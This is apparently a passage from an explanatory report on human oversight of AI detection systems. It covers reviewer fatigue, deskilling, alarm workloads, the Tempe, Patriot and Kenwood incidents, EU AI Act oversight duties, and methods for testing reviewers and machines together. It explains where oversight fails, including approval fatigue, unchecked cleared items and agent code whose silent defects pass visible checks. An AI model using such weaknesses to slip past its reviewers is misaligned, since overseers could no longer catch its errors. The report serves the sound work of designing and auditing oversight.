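A European rule requires screeners to spend at least ten minutes away from the images after every 20 minutes of viewing, though the evidence behind it is thin. At a checkpoint, screeners can move to another position for those ten minutes and open bags or direct passengers. CASRA (2018) points out that this is harder to arrange in remote screening, where there may be nothing else to do.

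An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues that the limit was probably based on vigilance research, in which performance often falls after about 15 minutes. Their 2023 paper, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, reports that it did not come from research on X-ray images. Studies of X-ray screening only partly support the limit. In one, professional screeners' hit rate fell after the first of four hours, but so did their false alarms and response times, which suggests they had become less willing to flag a bag rather than less able to see threats. In another, novices did equally well over an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked.

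Breast screening gives even less reason to expect a decline. Specialists' performance mostly improved as they worked through a batch, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. But unlike people watching live video, they could look at each image for as long as they needed, so this result does not justify long shifts in a camera room.

Screeners' pace seems to matter more than how long they have been working. Buser and colleagues' four-month study and Meuter and Lacherez's study both found that performance declined over time only at a high pace. At that pace, Meuter and Lacherez's screeners found 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Neither study assigned the pace at random, though. Bags come fastest at busy times, when noise and impatient passengers may also play a part, and some screeners work faster than others.

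In Buser and colleagues' analysis, time on task, pace, time of day and the date together explained 1.8% of the variation in whether screeners found a projected threat, while differences between individual screeners explained 9.9%. Finding out which reviewers miss the most threats is therefore probably more important than refining the break schedule.

For still images, a sensible schedule limits the number of images per minute and lets reviewers stop when they are tired. Screeners in Buser's laboratory study reported less distress when they had breaks, which is reason enough to provide them even if detection stays the same. Reviewers need shorter turns on live video because they get only one chance to see each event. Rotation can help in both cases if the next job is a different task, rather than the same task at another set of screens.

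### What happens to unaided skill

A break can restore a reviewer's attention, but it may not restore a skill that has gone unused. The best-known evidence of lost skill in medical imaging comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced adenoma-marking software at the end of 2021. After that, the doctors used the software for some examinations but not others.

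The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill.

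The design cannot show that the software caused the drop, because there were no comparison centres without AI and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The two periods also had different patients, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. Workload is another obvious possible explanation, because the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to nearly 1,400. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The detection rate also differs from a miss rate, since nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor overlooked.

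If the software did cause the drop, a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, because three months is a short time to forget something done thousands of times. A doctor who has grown used to marks on the screen may search less actively when there are none. The old habit might return within a few examinations, while a lost skill would need retraining. A study could distinguish between these explanations by following doctors for several weeks after the software is switched off, preferably alongside colleagues who never had it.

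In the small, controlled life-support experiment, students worked with an aid for three 40-minute blocks and then had to manage without it. They diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. The two groups that had kept controlling the system by hand during repairs got better at it, while the group whose aid had done this for them got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, and two hours with an aid can't show how skills change over a career. Still, the only skill that declined was one the aid had taken over. The students had kept checking diagnoses, which may have been enough practice to maintain their ability to diagnose faults.

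The obvious remedy is to have reviewers do part of their work without AI. Airlines and hospitals can make a plausible case for this, but the Polish study gives little reason to assume it is enough. Its doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided during the period when their detection rate fell. Either that much unaided practice did not protect them, or something other than AI caused the decline. Either way, the study provides no evidence that a weekly session without AI would preserve a reviewer's skill.

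Unaided practice can, however, show whether reviewers still have the skill, if the images contain known targets. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing that one reviewer's hit rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, an operator needs about 290 known targets before the change and another 290 after it. A screener in the airport study saw roughly 290 in four months. A team of 20 would see as many in a week, so a decline that affects everyone shows up much sooner than a decline in one person. The targets must be equally difficult in both periods, and the operator must take the first measurement before introducing the AI.

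Practising unaided on live work leads to more missed targets if the machine is good. Suppose that reviewers miss 10% of targets with the machine and 30% without it. Doing a tenth of the work unaided raises the overall miss rate from 10% to 12%. The operator can avoid most of that increase by running the machine on the same items after the reviewer has answered and having someone look again at anything it flags. Practising on archived images with confirmed targets avoids the risk altogether, but reviewers will know that it is an exercise, so their results may reflect their ability more than their usual performance on an ordinary shift.

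## Giving reviewers the time and authority to intervene

A reviewer's attention and skill are of little use if their decision has no effect. In October 2025, officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly cancelled an AI system's alert about a gun at a high school, but armed police still handcuffed a 16-year-old there. To change an outcome, a reviewer needs access to the raw record, enough time to examine it, the authority to stop any resulting action, and an assurance that they will not be penalized for a justified delay.

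### What it takes to change an outcome

The raw record is the original image, video or signal. A reviewer who sees only the label "gun, 91%" can decide whether to believe the machine but cannot check it. The power to stop means that the reviewer's decision is enough to keep the bag on the belt or the police away. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their framework for human oversight on the similar idea that overseers must understand when to act and have enough control to do it. They warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so.

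Failure at any one stage of a review can let a mistake through, even if the other stages go well. Suppose a reviewer can open the raw record for 90% of the machine's mistakes, has enough time for 90% of those, recognises 90% of the ones examined properly, and stops the response in 90% of the cases recognised. The reviewer then prevents 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the mistakes. Recognising every mistake examined properly would raise this only to about 73%.

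The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. If the system acts unless someone objects, a reviewer who is busy with another alarm has in effect agreed.

Waiting has a cost when the target is real. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is false, *d* the probability that waiting would reveal this, *F* the harm of acting on a false alarm, and *R* the extra harm that the wait causes when the alarm is true. Waiting is then worthwhile when

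*q* × *d* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *R*

If 99% of alarms are false and waiting a minute would expose nine tenths of the false ones, the wait is justified unless *R* is more than about 89 times *F*. *R* would never be that large for an alarm about a penknife, but it might be for one about a gunman. Managers should decide in advance how long reviewers may wait for each kind of alarm, and tell them. A reviewer who waits the full time allowed has then followed the rule, even if the alarm turns out to be true.

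### Thirty seconds an alarm

Suppose a machine raises 600 alarms an hour and five reviewers share them equally. Without breaks, each reviewer has 30 seconds per alarm. Under the European airport rule on breaks, a reviewer is at the screen for 40 minutes an hour, which reduces the time per alarm to 20 seconds.

The average doesn't show which alarms get too little time. Suppose 480 of the alarms are easy and take 15 seconds each, while 120 are doubtful and take two minutes each because the reviewer has to replay the video or open a second camera. The easy alarms use 7,200 seconds. Five reviewers with breaks have 12,000 seconds in total, which leaves 4,800 for the doubtful alarms. That is 40 seconds each, a third of the time needed for the cases that most need a person.

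Handling all 600 alarms properly takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours of work in every hour. That requires six people at their screens at all times, or nine on the shift to allow for breaks. But alarms do not arrive evenly, and if they arrive at random, the queue for six fully occupied reviewers keeps growing. A standard queueing approximation gives an average wait of roughly 25 seconds with seven people at their screens and under ten seconds with eight. Keeping eight at their screens requires a shift of 12, more than twice the original five.

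An operator who cannot employ 12 people can reduce the number of alarms, slow the flow of items, or decide openly which alarms to leave unexamined. Otherwise, reviewers will choose which alarms to skip as they work, and nobody will record those choices.

### Three failures in the field

Official investigations of three accidents show how differently oversight can fail. Each case had a person in a position to intervene.

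| | Tempe, 2018 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Kenwood High School, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine reported | An object that it kept reclassifying | A missile heading for the battery | A possible gun |
| What people saw | The operator was looking down until the last second | A missile symbol, and no reply to an identification signal | Reviewers saw no gun; the principal saw the alert but not its cancellation |
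| Who could stop the response | The operator, by braking or steering | The crew, by holding fire | School safety officials, until someone else called the police |
| What failed | Attention, with no automatic braking behind it | Information, training and time | Communication of the cancellation |

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 45 mph, the car was then roughly 110 metres away.

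Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. By the time it detected an imminent collision, avoiding one required harder braking than its specifications allowed. Uber had designed the system not to make an emergency stop in that situation and relied on the operator instead. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

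The operator could steer and brake, and the road was lit by street lights, but she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency, although her phone use makes it easy to blame her as an individual. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route it had already completed once that evening. A camera faced the operator, so Uber could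 have checked how often its operators looked away.

Uber expected its unfinished system to fail sometimes, and it left one operator as the last protection. After the crash, it made Volvo's emergency braking available while the self-driving system was on. The braking works whether or not the operator is watching, which matters when there are less than six seconds to act.

### Patriot missiles in the Iraq war

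Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for this class covered many kinds of missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had a power fault that its crew did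 not know about. A second, unencrypted challenge might have worked, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They could have held fire but had little reason to. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

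Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and crews trained that way need explicit permission to wait. Their training had also not focused on false alarms or on the threats specific to Iraq.

In a second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

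*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the campaign. That is a positive predictive value of 82%, which is excellent by the standards of sensor review. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two errors killed three people, even though they amounted to an error rate of only about 0.005% of flights.

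Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that the crews' training did not cover it. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the army had taught them. Crews can make little use of the authority to hold fire if they do not know when the system tends to be wrong.

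The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but a confirmation step alone would not have been enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that in some of the incidents a person had confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. They compare Patriot with AEGIS, a similar Navy system whose crews learn to rely more on their own judgement. Yet in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one. Operators given more control would therefore also need better information and practice under pressure.

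### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The school case is the reverse of Patriot, because the reviewers were right. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. School safety staff check each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline for the evening of 20 October at Kenwood High School:

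- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

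The student had been holding a bag of chips. The Banner, a local news outlet, quotes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, although the company blamed the lighting on the bag. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

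The review took two minutes at most, and the cancellation came 11 minutes before the principal's report. More time or training for the reviewers would not have changed the outcome. They could cancel the alert in the software, but anyone who had already received it was still free to act on it. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alerts once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

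Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school system sends alerts to staff outside the safety office only for their awareness, but each extra recipient might act on a cancelled alert. If ten such recipients each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of calling the police over any cancelled alert, 1,000 cancelled alerts will lead to about ten needless calls. Omnilert had sent the county's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required the police.

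The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year, and the school system accepted the recommendations. Training may help, but a principal who believes there is a gun and cannot reach the safety office has good reason to call the police. A more reliable remedy is to display the cancellation across the image and have the police dispatcher ask whether the safety office has validated the alert.

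Communicating cancellations better does not help when reviewers validate a false alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier check in which the company's own staff review alerts before passing them to schools, so a false alert may get past several people. In November 2026, four teenagers who say police detained them at Kenwood sued the company, the county and school and police officials. They want a court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. The teenagers' claims are allegations, but the procedures they request address the failure the inspector general found.

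### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to intervene and to remain alert to automation bias. Article 14 also includes a two-person check for biometric identification. Operators should consult the current official text for the details of that check and when each duty applies to their kind of system.

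The mention of automation bias is welcome, but warning people about it does little by itself. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a similar warning. The power to override an output can also be too narrow. Officials at Kenwood overrode the machine, but the response went ahead without them.

### Does a duty of oversight help?

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that it moves the blame to the person at the screen. Mitchell and colleagues write that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to double-check the output without giving them the means to do so. Rules describe what overseers must be able to do but seldom address whether they can realistically do it for each decision. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but the complaint applies equally to a reviewer with 20 seconds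 for each alarm. The Tempe crash gives the critics some support, since the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's failures only as contributing factors.

A second criticism is that a human check reassures the public without protecting it. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security. Sometimes intervention adds to the danger. For example, US Navy F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. This resembles the evidence that reviewers can worsen a machine's decisions when it performs better than they do.

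Both criticisms are right about a duty that only requires a person to be present. Such a duty would have changed nothing in Tempe, Kuwait or Baltimore County, where people were already in place. A duty to give reviewers workable conditions, and to show that those conditions work, would have been harder to satisfy. Uber would have had to show that its operators watched the road, the army would have had to show that its crews could recognise a false missile track, and the school system would have had to show that a cancellation reached everyone who had received the alert.

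Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a role that an organisation assigns deliberately, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Critics of human oversight would also keep people involved. Mitchell and colleagues want systems that support the overseer's attention and judgement, and Kahn wants militaries to design their organisations and training around human limits. It is unclear whether regulators will ask for evidence that oversight reduces harm. If a company can comply by showing a job title and a training certificate, the duty to provide oversight will mostly protect the company.

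Some operations will not reasonably be able to meet the conditions. They should rely on a safeguard that needs no reviewer, such as automatic braking or a compulsory search, or not use the system for that task. A reviewer who cannot intervene adds no protection and may be blamed in a later investigation.

### Putting the conditions in writing

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. *Real-time* overseers correct individual outputs, *systemic* overseers look for patterns and change the system or how people use it, and *compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts. This division helps to identify where oversight failed. At Kenwood, real-time oversight worked, but nobody responsible for the system as a whole had made sure that a cancellation would stop the response. With Patriot, testers knew about the misclassifications but the crews did not, so information had not passed between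 the layers.

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate *friction*, meaning points where the system makes the user stop and think. They also recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and preserving their skills. But friction takes time. Five extra seconds on each of 600 alarms an hour adds 50 minutes of work to every hour, so friction belongs on the few decisions with serious consequences. A system could, for example, require a reviewer to play the original video before validating an alert that will bring armed police.

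They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight produces training data for the next version of the system. In sensor review, this would happen if hurried approvals became labels. An operator should keep decisions made under excessive time pressure out of the training data, or have someone check them first.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight arrangements. For sensor review, the document should cover at least these points:

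1. How many seconds a reviewer has for each alarm in the busiest hour, after breaks, and how many a doubtful alarm needs.
2. Who can stop the response at each stage, and how the order reaches everyone who received the alarm. The operator should rehearse this with outside bodies such as the police, using an alert that a reviewer cancels halfway through.
3. What the system does if nobody answers in time, and who chose that default.
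4. How long a reviewer may hold an item without asking permission. Managers should not rate reviewers by the number of alarms they clear in an hour, because that penalises every justified delay.
5. Who tells reviewers about newly discovered weaknesses in the machine, and how quickly.
6. Who can slow the flow of items or switch the machine off when the queue grows too long. At least one person with this power should be on every shift.

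## Testing the combined system and monitoring it in use

Even if reviewers have a clear display, enough time and the power to stop a response, the operator may not know how many targets the combined system misses. To find out, the operator has to test the reviewer alone, the machine alone, and both together under working conditions. Some testing must continue throughout the system's use, because sensors, software, targets and reviewers all change.

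### Three arms

Suppose an operator runs the three tests on 400 confirmed targets and 2,000 harmless items, with these invented results:

| Arm | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 120 (30%) | 200 (10%) |
| Machine alone | 40 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| Both together, reviewer decides | 64 (16%) | 60 (3%) |

The combined system raises far fewer false alarms than the machine alone but misses 24 more targets. The reviewer dismissed 36 of the 360 targets that the machine marked and missed 28 of the 40 that it left unmarked.

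An accuracy test of the machine gives only the middle row. Adding a test of the unaided reviewer still doesn't show how the reviewer responds to a mark or to its absence. In the heart-sound trial, for example, a test of the participants alone could not have predicted how many correct answers they would give up. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US medical regulator's guidance on testing detection software for radiology, lists several factors that can affect the result, including when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are, and whether the reader knows what the software is designed to mark.

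Researchers often leave out a test of the AI working alone. More than nine in ten of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* lack one, so they can show whether the AI helped people, but not whether people and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

A basic version of the test has five steps:

1. Write down the software version, the alarm threshold, the highest acceptable miss and false alarm rates, and how to score each answer. Do this before anyone sees a result.
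2. Collect items that represent the real work, including its difficult cases. The people who establish which items contain targets should not also be reviewers in the test. The FDA also advises against adding cases because of how the software performed on them, since this would distort its measured accuracy.
3. Run the machine alone and treat every alarm as a final decision.
4. Divide the items randomly into two halves. Reviewers inspect one half with the machine and the other without it, then swap at least four weeks later, when they are less likely to remember the images.
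5. In the combined arm, reproduce an ordinary shift, with its pace, breaks, other duties and rules for dismissing alarms. Score the final action, such as whether anyone opened the bag.

If reviewers answer once before seeing the machine's output and again afterward, they may put less effort into the first answer because they know they will get another chance. That would make the machine look more helpful than it is. The FDA suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the first answer, and not telling reviewers until that answer is final.

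### Why extra targets flatter the reviewer

Laboratory tests can greatly understate the real miss rate, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Half the items in a test may contain a target, since otherwise reviewers would have to inspect thousands of harmless ones. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed less than half as many cancers in the laboratory as in the clinic.

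Extra targets in a test also make the machine's alarms look more trustworthy, because a much larger share of the alarms are correct. Reviewers who accept nearly every alarm in the laboratory may dismiss many at work. The test can therefore understate how often reviewers dismiss correct alarms, as well as how often they overlook targets.

Laboratory tests contain more targets than actual work does. They are still a good way to reject a bad display or choose between two procedures, since the extra targets affect both options being compared. To estimate the miss rate in actual work, an operator needs known targets that appear about as rarely as real ones.

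### Planting the machine's errors

Threat image projection adds known targets to live work, but the operator also needs to know what reviewers do when the machine is wrong. Finding out requires a test item for each kind of machine error.

| Planted error | Test item | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | A confirmed target without a mark | The same item, inspected by reviewers who have no machine |
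| False alarm | A confirmed harmless item with a mark | The same item without the mark |
| Misplaced mark | A confirmed target with a mark on something else | The same target without any mark |

To test whether reviewers catch missed targets, it is better to use real misses from earlier tests than to delete the marks from targets that the machine found. Deleting marks is the easiest method, but those targets are probably easier to see than real misses, so the test will overstate how well reviewers do. If there are too few real misses, the operator can delete marks from difficult targets and report those results separately. For false alarms and misplaced marks, the operator should put the marks on objects that the machine has wrongly flagged before.

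Reviewers should also point to the target. Otherwise, someone who sends a bag for a search because of a harmless object gets credit for finding the knife beside it.

The planted items must also include correct alarms, or reviewers will learn that the machine is wrong on test items. Suppose an operator plants 150 targets that the machine has marked and 150 that it has not. Reviewers dismiss 15 of the marked targets (10%) and miss 105 of the unmarked ones (70%), so the raw miss rate is 40%. But if the machine marks 90% of targets in ordinary work, the estimated miss rate there is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%.

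The operator can tell reviewers that tests take place, then vary the time, the position in the queue and the type of error so that reviewers can't anticipate each test. Any message about a test should come after the reviewer's final answer. The average difficulty of the test items should stay about the same from month to month, or a harder batch will look like a decline in performance. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each fictional threat by how often an airport's screeners had missed it over a year, and other operators could use the same measure to match their test items.

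Planted errors can test only the failures somebody thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from the paper. Nobody knows how closely the 100 errors resemble those in real papers. A sensor operator faces the same uncertainty about planted errors, and should add each real failure discovered to the planted collection.

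The test collection also becomes less reliable with reuse, because reviewers remember images and a supplier who learns the results can adjust the software to suit the test cases. The FDA recommends drawing test cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each is used, logging access, and giving developers only summary results.

### Planted errors in live work

A test must not put anyone in real danger. An operator can add test items to the stream but should never hide a genuine alarm or move its mark, and must keep the test from triggering a real response.

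Evans and colleagues solved this problem in a working hospital. They gave each old mammogram an invented name, record number and birth date, keeping only the true year of birth, and blocked the case from official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal final report learned then that the case was a test. The hospital's ethics board had approved the experiment, and all 14 radiologists had consented. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

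Planting a test gun in a school's security camera feed is much more dangerous than planting a test mammogram, because the alert may reach people who don't know about the test. At Kenwood High School, a cancelled alert still brought armed police. Where an alert can lead to an armed response, operations should test with recorded footage in a separate exercise, with the connection to the police switched off. The same applies to air defence.

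For other live tests, somebody on duty should have the list of test items and be able to stop the test at once. Reviewers must treat every item as real until the system identifies it as a test, and if the system does not, the normal response goes ahead. Test items also take reviewers' time away from real ones, so the operator should suspend testing when the queue is long.

Reviewers should know in advance how the operator will use their results. Each radiologist in the hospital experiment saw only about eight planted cases. A reviewer who normally misses 20% of targets has a one-in-five chance of missing at least three of eight, so disciplining people over so few cases would punish bad luck.

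### Estimating shared misses

The joint miss formula needs the correlation between the two checkers' errors, φ. An operator can calculate it by comparing the reviewer-alone and machine-alone arms, target by target. In the invented test, the results might be:

| | Reviewer missed | Reviewer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine missed | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Machine found | 98 | 262 | 360 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

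φ = (22 × 262 − 18 × 98) ÷ √(40 × 360 × 120 × 280) ≈ 0.18

If the errors were independent, the human reviewer would also miss 30% of the 40 targets the machine missed, or 12 targets (3% of the total). Both missed 22 targets, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 8%, so the correlation is unlikely to be chance. A test with only 40 targets would have produced about two shared misses, too few to show whether the errors were correlated.

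The reviewer's answers in this table must come from the arm without the machine. The reviewer missed 22 of the 40 unmarked targets in that arm and 28 in the combined arm. Relying on the machine may have caused the extra six misses, and counting them here would confuse the effect of reliance with the effect of some targets being hard for both the reviewer and the machine. Each type of target also needs its own table if there are enough targets, because φ depends on the mixture of easy and hard ones.

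Records from live work usually lack the top left cell, since nobody investigates an item that both checkers cleared. Estimating that number by assuming that the errors are independent fails when they are correlated, which is when an operator most needs to know about shared misses. In this example, the assumption gives 98 × 18 ÷ 262, or about 7 shared misses, but the true number is 22.

Following up cleared items can supply some of the missing information. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system had a sensitivity of 91% when the researchers counted only cancers that screening had found, and 54% when they added those diagnosed over the following 39 months. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening, so the lower figure understates the system's sensitivity. But a test that includes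 only the targets people have found overstates how well both the machine and the people perform.

### How many targets a test needs

Suppose that reviewers and machine together miss none of *n* independent planted targets. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

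If none of 300 targets is missed, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. At a natural prevalence of one in 1,000, about 300,000 items would be needed to include 300 real targets, and someone would have to verify every item to know that none had been missed.

Planting targets removes the need to investigate every item, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of items reviewers must inspect. At one planted target per 1,000 items, the test takes 300,000 items, or 30 days for a team that handles 10,000 a day. At one per 100, the test takes three days, but prevalence rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. The slower test is better unless the operator needs an answer urgently.

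A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 targets. If the operator plans to use 775 targets and allows up to three misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 1%, and the same system has a 46% chance of passing. The operator must choose the number of targets beforehand, because adding more after a disappointing result makes the bound invalid.

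The targets must be independent. Showing the same 30 images to ten reviewers produces 300 answers, but reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same images. If answers to the same image have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to nearly 3%. A result for guns does not measure how well reviewers detect knives, which need their own 300 targets.

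Many operations will have miss rates well above 1%. An operator needs roughly 250 targets to estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within five percentage points. Measuring a difference between study arms in live work takes far more items. Germany's PRAIM study screened more than 460,000 women, but Eisemann and colleagues could only estimate that detection was between 5.7% and 30.8% higher with AI than without it.

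### Auditing cleared items

Once the system is in use, a second person can check a random sample of cleared items, but the sample usually has to be very large to reveal missed targets. If the system in the invented example handles 100,000 items, 100 of them targets, it clears nearly 97,000, including 16 targets. A random sample of 1,000 cleared items would contain at least one of those 16 about 15% of the time. A second reviewer who catches 70% of such targets would find a missed target in about one of every nine audits.

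An audit that finds no missed targets therefore provides almost no reassurance. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with missed targets in up to 0.3% of cleared items, or about 290 in total, which is more than the 100 targets there were to begin with.

An audit finds more missed targets when it concentrates on suspicious items, such as those just below the alarm threshold and those where the reviewer dismissed an alarm. Suppose that ten of the 16 missed targets are among the 5,000 cleared items with the highest machine scores. Rereading 1,000 of those items would include about two missed targets, 12 times as many as a random sample of all cleared items. To estimate the total in the high-scoring group, the operator divides the number found by the share of items reread (0.2) and by the share of targets that the second reviewer catches (0.7). Finding one target would give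 an estimate of about seven.

An audit still needs a small random sample because a machine can confidently give a target a low score, and an audit of only high scores would never include it. The second reviewer should not see the first answer, and the sample should contain some planted targets to measure how many the second reviewer catches. Later events can also reveal missed targets, such as a diagnosis between screenings or a weapon found at another checkpoint.

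### What an override rate can hide

Many operators track how often reviewers override the machine. A low rate may mean that the machine is usually right or that reviewers have stopped checking it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. A high rate may also have several causes, including careful reviewers, a poor machine or reviewers who distrust a good one.

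Suppose that the machine is wrong on a share *e* of items, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and wrongly reverse a share *w* of its correct answers. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

| | Machine wrong (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct answers reversed (*w*) | Override rate | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 80% | 1% | 4.2% | 0.8% of items |
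| June | 8% | 40% | 1% | 4.1% | 4.8% of items |

The machine has become less accurate and the reviewers less careful, so six times as many errors go uncorrected, but the override rate has hardly changed. The operator can tell the two changes apart by planting errors, because it then knows when the machine was wrong. The operator should also count dismissed alarms separately from targets that reviewers added, since a single override rate combines them.

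### Can behaviour reveal weak oversight?

Watching for signs of inattention would take much less effort than continuing to plant errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check despite containing a *silent defect* in two. Smart glasses recorded where people looked, a watch recorded heart and breathing signals, and software logged what they typed and tested.

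Asking people whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and after 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

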